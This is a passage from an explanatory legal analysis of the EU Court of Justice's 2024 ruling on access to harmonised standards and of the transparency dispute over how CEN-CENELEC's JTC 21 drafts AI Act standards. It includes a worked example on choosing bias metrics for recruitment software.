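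Both sides read more into the Court's silence on copyright than it supports. CEN and CENELEC emphasised that the judgment had not called copyright into question, and their Danish member, Danish Standards, repeated this in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). That is true, but only because the Court did not answer the question. The standards bodies can no longer rely on the General Court's acceptance of copyright either, because the Grand Chamber set aside that court's entire judgment.

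The appellants' lawyers said the outcome "will require a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). They argued that national organisations would no longer be able to sell harmonised standards, because the Commission must now provide them free of charge. But the judgment imposes a duty on the Commission and does not prohibit the sale of standards, although free copies may ruin the market for paid ones.

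Article 16 of Regulation 1049/2001 preserves existing copyright rules that limit what people may do with documents they have obtained, which supports CEN and CENELEC on this point. If Public.Resource.Org posted the toy standards on its own website, a standards body could still sue it for infringement, and a court would have to decide the question that the Grand Chamber left open. Public.Resource.Org has already won a similar case in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *ASTM v Public.Resource.Org* (2023) that posting free copies of standards incorporated into law was fair use. EU copyright law, however, has no general fair-use exception.

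### What kind of access the judgment requires

The judgment requires free access to harmonised standards only in the narrowest sense, though commentary often says simply that standards must now be free. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, a generally careful case note, summarises the ruling as requiring that harmonised standards "be made available free of charge", which could mean several things.

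| Form of access | What people can do | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Ask for a particular standard that the Commission holds, and receive it | Required for the four standards, and presumably for other cited ones |
| Free online reading | Read any harmonised standard without making a request | The Court did not order it |
| Publication in the Official Journal | Consult an official text, normally in every EU language | The Court did not order it, but without it a standard may not bind the public generally |
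| Freedom to copy | Repost, translate or sell the text | The Court did not decide |

The Court's reasoning is broader than its order. The appellants had challenged the refusal of a single request, and the Court only annulled that refusal. But if the rule of law requires free access to EU law, it is hard to see why citizens should have to request a harmonised standard by number and wait for an official to reply, when they can read a directive without doing so. A court that applied paragraph 81 literally could well require general online access.

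### How the Commission gives access now

The Commission has since set up a web page where people can obtain harmonised standards after logging in with an EU Login account, the EU institutions' general user account. This is simpler than formally applying for each document, but readers still have to register, which they do not have to do to read ordinary legislation.

A dispute over environmental standards shows some limits of the right of access. According to decision C(2025) 899 of the European Commission (2025), an applicant received no answer within the legal time limit and lodged a second (confirmatory) application on 29 July 2024. The department responsible for standards replied on 13 November and pointed the applicant to the web page. It explained that for one standard, EN ISO 14020:2001 on environmental labels, the Commission held only the cover and foreword in English. Regulation 1049/2001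 gives access to documents an institution holds and does not oblige it to buy or create others. An applicant may therefore be unable to obtain a standard from the Commission even though the Commission has cited it.

The format of the documents is also in dispute. On 13 November 2024 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know sued again, this time over an implied refusal to supply documents "in the format requested or in an existing format" (Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 13 November 2024* (2025)). Regulation 1049/2001 requires institutions to have full regard to the applicant's preference when they supply a document in an existing format. Someone who wants to search a long standard, quote from it or compare two versions needs a usable file. The case, T-580/24, could decide whether the Commission may meet its duty through a controlled system that it chooses.

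### ISO and IEC's challenge

Many European standards reproduce an international text that CEN or CENELEC has adopted and given a European number. Those from ISO carry the prefix "EN ISO". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) supplies such texts for electrical standards. Neither ISO nor the IEC took part in the Public.Resource.Org case, but disclosing an EN ISO standard also discloses ISO's text.

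In December 2024 the two organisations asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 (T-631/24). They argue that the Commission did not consult them before disclosure, did not assess separately whether there was an overriding public interest in releasing international standards, and did not consider the effect on the EU's international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025).

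Article 4(4) of Regulation 1049/2001 requires an institution to consult the third party that wrote a document unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed. The Commission can argue that the Grand Chamber made this clear for cited standards, so it need not consult ISO and IEC. They can reply that the Grand Chamber considered only standards that CEN had written at the Commission's request. The Commission does not request, supervise or finance ISO standards in the same way, so that part of the 2024 reasoning applies poorly to them. The reasoning about legal effects still applies in full, because a manufacturer gets the same presumption of conformity from a cited EN ISO standard as from one that CEN wrote itself, and an injured person has the same need to read it.

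The complaint about international relations could be the most difficult for the Commission. It falls under Article 4(1), which, unlike Article 4(2), has no exception for an overriding public interest. If disclosure would harm the EU's international relations, the public interest recognised in 2024 could not outweigh that harm. But ISO and IEC are private associations, and the General Court may doubt that a copyright dispute with them would harm international relations. No judgment in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

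The dispute matters in practice whoever wins. If adoption means free disclosure, ISO and IEC could make it harder for CEN and CENELEC to adopt their texts. European drafters would then have to write more from scratch or depart from the rules that exporters follow elsewhere. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists the access question's effect on the use of international standards among the reasons the EU needs new legislation.

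### Who pays if standards are free?

Standards bodies use sales income to finance their work, and Kanevskaia expects the judgment to have profound consequences for them. They mostly do not pay the experts on drafting committees, but they still need people to run the secretariat, edit the text, organise the public enquiry and maintain the standard. The loss of income will probably be uneven. CEN and CENELEC also publish many standards that do not support any EU law, and their national members can continue to charge for those. Some companies will also keep paying for harmonised standards to get a translation, automatic updates or a licence to share the text among their staff.

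If sales fall, the obvious alternatives are higher fees for members and participants or more public money. Higher fees would make it harder for small firms and civil society groups to take part. More public money would make the standards bodies more dependent on the Commission, which already funds some of their work. The Court counted this funding as evidence of the Commission's central role, so a larger subsidy would also strengthen the case for treating standards as public acts. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, does not choose between these options in its position on the revision of the law, but asks for a "sound, financially viable, and sustainable solution" on access.

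### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission announced a revision of Regulation 1025/2012 in January 2025 and published an evaluation of the existing rules that July, according to the European Commission (2025). Delay was the main concern, but the 2024 judgment also influenced the plans. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, said the revision would implement the Court's rulings. According to a summary by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, Roty took the rulings to mean that standards "should be public, free, and accessible". This is a generous interpretation of a judgment about four documents, and it suggests the Commission no longer wants to defend the old system of access.

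On 6 October 2026, the Commission adopted a proposal to create dedicated repositories giving free access to standards developed under EU law (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The Commission describes this as codifying the Court's rulings, but a public repository would go further, because people could read the standards without first requesting them. It would still be unclear whether they may copy and repost the text. A repository also would not automatically count as publication in the Official Journal, so the problem from the cigarette case could remain. The EUbusiness report mentions no replacement for the income that standards bodies would lose.

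The proposal mainly aims to speed up standardisation, cutting the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, let interim documents support conformity until the full standard is finished, and allow other standards organisations to contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised. It also clarifies when the Commission may adopt common specifications as a fallback. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, warns in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that the procedure differs from the one in another pending Commission proposal, and wants common specifications to remain a last resort. It also notes a new duty on standards bodies to publish a list of the stakeholders involved in each standard.

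Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. On 3 December 2026, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms. Until a new law takes effect, people who want to read a harmonised standard for free have to rely on Regulation 1049/2001 and the Commission's web page.

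## The challenge to the AI Act's standards

The 2024 judgment lets people read a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it. Critics of the AI Act consider that too late, because a committee has by then decided how much protection people will get. Their argument has four premises:

1. A cited harmonised standard has legal effects and forms part of EU law.
2. Standards for high-risk AI systems involve value choices about fundamental rights as well as technical choices.
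3. Private committees make those choices.
4. People who make such choices in rules with legal effects should do so openly and answer for them.

On this argument, public-law duties of openness and accountability should apply to the drafting of the standards, and the Commission must ensure that they do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches corporate lobbying, made a similar argument in a complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The two judgments support some of the argument's premises more strongly than others.

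| Premise | James Elliott (2016) | Public.Resource.Org (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited standards have legal effects | Supported (paragraphs 40 and 42) | Supported (paragraphs 70 and 80) |
| AI standards involve value choices | Not addressed; the case concerned sulphur in rock | Not addressed; the case concerned toys and nickel |
| Private committees make the choices | Partly supported: CEN wrote the standard, but under the Commission's control (paragraph 43) | Partly supported: the Court stressed the Commission's central role (paragraph 72) |
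| The drafting should be open and accountable | The Court mentioned monitoring by the Commission, not by the public (paragraph 45) | Supported only for access to the finished standard (paragraphs 81 to 85) |

The premise about value choices needs support from other sources. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) found that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry into the complaint, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have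 to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices".

The critics want different remedies. Corporate Europe Observatory wants an open and balanced drafting process. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer federation, goes further and opposes any use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check draft laws to ensure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. The 2024 judgment helps the campaign for openness more than it helps BEUC's, since the Court did not object to private bodies writing harmonised standards.

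### A standard on bias in recruitment

Suppose JTC 21 writes a standard for testing bias, and a company sells software that shortlists job applicants. An employer uses the software on 400 men and 400 women. Judging by the employer's past appraisals of similar staff, 200 of the men and 100 of the women are suitable for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
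| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| All applicants shortlisted | 180 of 400 (45%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) |

The software passes if the standard requires equal error rates, because it treats suitable men and women alike and unsuitable men and women alike. It may fail if the standard requires similar shortlisting rates, because a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 61% of a man's.

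Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let *s* be the share of a group's applicants who are suitable, *t* the share of suitable applicants the software shortlists, and *f* the share of unsuitable ones it shortlists. The group's shortlisting rate is then *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both sexes, the gap between the men's and women's rates is (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *s*, here 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5 percentage points. The gap disappears only if men and women are equally likely to be suitable or the software is no better than chance.

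The drafters therefore have to choose between two ideas of equality. If they use a test of error rates, they treat the employer's past appraisals as a fair measure of suitability, although those appraisals may reflect discrimination. A test of shortlisting rates does not rely on the appraisals, but it can require the employer to pass over applicants who appear better suited.

A test of shortlisting rates also needs a threshold. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach that ratio with a shortlist of the same length, 19 places would have to go to women instead of men. A threshold of 0.6 would require no change. EU equality directives set no numerical threshold, but prohibit apparently neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Courts apply that test case by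 case.

JTC 21 could avoid choosing a metric by letting each provider select and document its own, much as the Joint Research Centre expected for accuracy. A company would then make the value choice instead of the committee, and this approach would be hard to reconcile with the ban on arbitrary choices in the Commission's checklist. But under the same checklist, drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard that sets a limit on disparity comes close to interpreting discrimination law, but without a limit the provider has considerable discretion.

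Suppose that the Commission has cited the standard, the provider has followed it, and one of the 20 suitable women the software rejected complains to a market surveillance authority. The authority will have to rebut the presumption that the provider met the AI Act's requirements on bias. EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, an early critique by the digital rights network, refers to this effect when it describes providers as heavily incentivised to follow standards.

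The presumption would not decide a discrimination claim against the employer, because it covers only the AI Act's requirements. *James Elliott* supports this, since the Court refused to extend the presumption to sales law. The parallel is not exact, because sales law was national law and the discrimination claim would rest on EU directives. The employer would probably still offer compliance with the standard as evidence that its selection method was justified, and a judge without statistical training might give that some weight.

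She could read the standard free of charge, but she would not learn from it how the software had performed on women. If she considers that the employer's decision harmed her fundamental rights, Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle her to a clear explanation from the employer of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. That right concerns the decision about her, not the results for other applicants. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant is not entitled to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information may count towards an inference of discrimination. To learn why the drafters had preferred one metric to another, and who had argued for it, she would need JTC 21's minutes.

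### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members in January 2025. According to Euronews (2025), it identified 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of those came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the total, or about 13 people.

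The group had no official list of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards organisation appointed each expert, and outsiders cannot log in to it. The count may therefore have missed or misclassified people, and it measures attendance rather than influence.

The Commission answered with a different figure, telling the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. In March 2025 JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission said it held no official statistics, and the questionnaire results are on the closed platform, so the public cannot check how many experts replied or how the task group classified them.

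The two figures are closer than they look. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 45% of members did not come from companies or consultancies, compared with "more than half" in the survey. The difference could be explained entirely by the survey counting some self-employed consultants as independents. The survey result is also consistent with the finding that civil society has few seats, because the Commission gave no separate figure for civil society.

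Classification is also a problem when describing who represents civil society. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported about 200 registered participants at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. It listed Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, among the representatives of civil society. SBS also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This role gives small firms real influence but does little for people such as rejected job applicants.

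The Commission argues that industry should have a strong role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve engineers, but it is less persuasive for choices such as that between error rates and shortlisting rates, where the people affected are not the users of the standard.

The EU pays on average 1.37 million euros a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, 833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and 366,000 to ETUC, for standardisation work in every field. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, while ECOS mostly just follows the AI work. The Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for civil society groups to contribute.

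The small drafting group of October 2025 probably made it harder for organisations with few experts to take part. CEN-CENELEC wanted experts who were already active to work on its six drafts, and an organisation with one part-time expert is less likely to have a place in the group than a company with four people on the committee.

### How far the Commission steers the drafting

In its January 2025 answers the Commission wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. Anjinho found this "difficult to reconcile with recent case law", since the Court in *James Elliott* had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to endorse or reject finished standards. But it retreated considerably from its original statement,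 now saying that it was not responsible for the *technical* content and accepting a duty to ensure that the bodies follow EU law in their procedures.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend plenary, working group and task group meetings, explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that could prevent citation. The Commission says they do not take part in the drafting. But its officials commented on every draft in February 2025, and experts who want the Commission to cite their standard have a strong reason to follow its advice.

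The more the Commission steers the drafting of the AI standards, the weaker the complaint that private committees make the rules, but the harder it is for the Commission to treat the committees' confidentiality as a purely private matter. If the Commission keeps its distance, the Court's description of a process that the Commission manages and monitors fits the AI standards poorly.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

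Corporate Europe Observatory first made an ordinary request for documents in May 2025, asking the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of that answer, which it would have had to do before going to court.

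It had complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their interests and clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission mainly argued that a standard has legal effects, and so forms part of EU law, only after citation. On this view, drafts, experts' contributions, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, so the 2024 judgment does not create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission concluded that it must refuse disclosure because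 releasing the documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The argument about citation is sound, because in both judgments the Court derived the status of standards from the presumption of conformity, but the duty to refuse access does not follow from it. The Court found one overriding public interest in 2024 and did not rule out others. Someone who requests minutes could cite the future standard's effect on fundamental rights, and the Commission would have to consider that on its merits. It would also have to explain how disclosure would cause commercial harm. Releasing a nearly finished draft for free could reduce the standards bodies' sales, but probably no one would have bought the minutes.

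Anjinho made a similar point in a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Court had taken no position on whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She called for a meeting by mid-June to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for such documents and whether it had legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open.

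It is also debatable whether the Commission holds JTC 21's documents. The Commission says they are on a platform it does not own, but five AI Office officials and a few colleagues can log in to the committee's folders. The Commission's argument is even weaker for drafts, because Regulation 1025/2012 obliges the standards bodies to send the Commission any draft it requests.

Disclosing the experts' names raises a separate problem. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. The Commission has also cited data protection, an exception that no public interest can override under Regulation 1049/2001. But data protection law allows disclosure if it is necessary. In *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled the EU food safety agency's refusal to reveal which outside expert had made which comment on draft pesticide guidance,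 because it considered the information necessary for checking the experts' impartiality. JTC 21's critics could argue the same, although EFSA is an EU body and held the information itself.

The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This objection addresses only part of the proposal, because a committee can publish its members' employers and clients without excluding anyone.

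In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the official summary of the case, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to promote more transparent procedures at the standards bodies, and made a series of suggestions.

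The European Ombudsman used firmer wording in her news item of 27 November, "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". It says she asked the Commission to "ensure" something of the standards bodies, not merely to encourage them. Neither wording binds the Commission. The official summary contains no finding that drafts, minutes or experts' names must be public.

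The finding about substantive review helps the Commission, but it is based on limited experience. By the date of the decision, the Commission appears to have cited only EN 18286, on quality management. The standards that involve the hardest choices about rights were still to come.

The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved stakeholders. That request expires in February 2027, and the Commission could make publishing affiliations and minutes a condition of the next one. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would risk losing the work. The October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would meet part of the complaint, because it includes a duty to list the stakeholders behind each standard.

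### Common specifications as an alternative

If the objection is that private bodies make value choices, the AI Act already offers a public alternative. The Commission can adopt common specifications, and one ground for doing so is that standards neglect fundamental rights. It would adopt them by an implementing act, on which a committee of member state representatives votes. The Official Journal would publish the full text in all official languages, and the EU courts could review it. The Commission must also keep a public register of such committees' agendas, summary records, voting results and the authorities their members come from. This is much of what Corporate Europe Observatory wants from JTC 21.

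The Commission prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It also says that it has the in-house expertise to assess AI standards, but a dozen officials who can review a draft may not be enough to write one. Common specifications would also be less flexible for companies, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas it may ignore a harmonised standard without giving reasons. Officials would face the same choice between error rates and shortlisting rates as the engineers, and would have no better formula for making it. The advantage of common specifications is that the public would know whom to hold responsible.

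The work could also be divided as it was in the nickel rules at issue in Public.Resource.Org, where the legislature set the limit and CEN supplied only a test method. For recruitment software, a public body could decide which disparities matter and how large they may be, and leave JTC 21 to specify how to measure them. This approach is in line with BEUC's demand that legislation be substantive enough to guide the drafters. It would require many separate decisions, though, because a limit that suits shortlisting job applicants may not suit credit scoring or exam marking.
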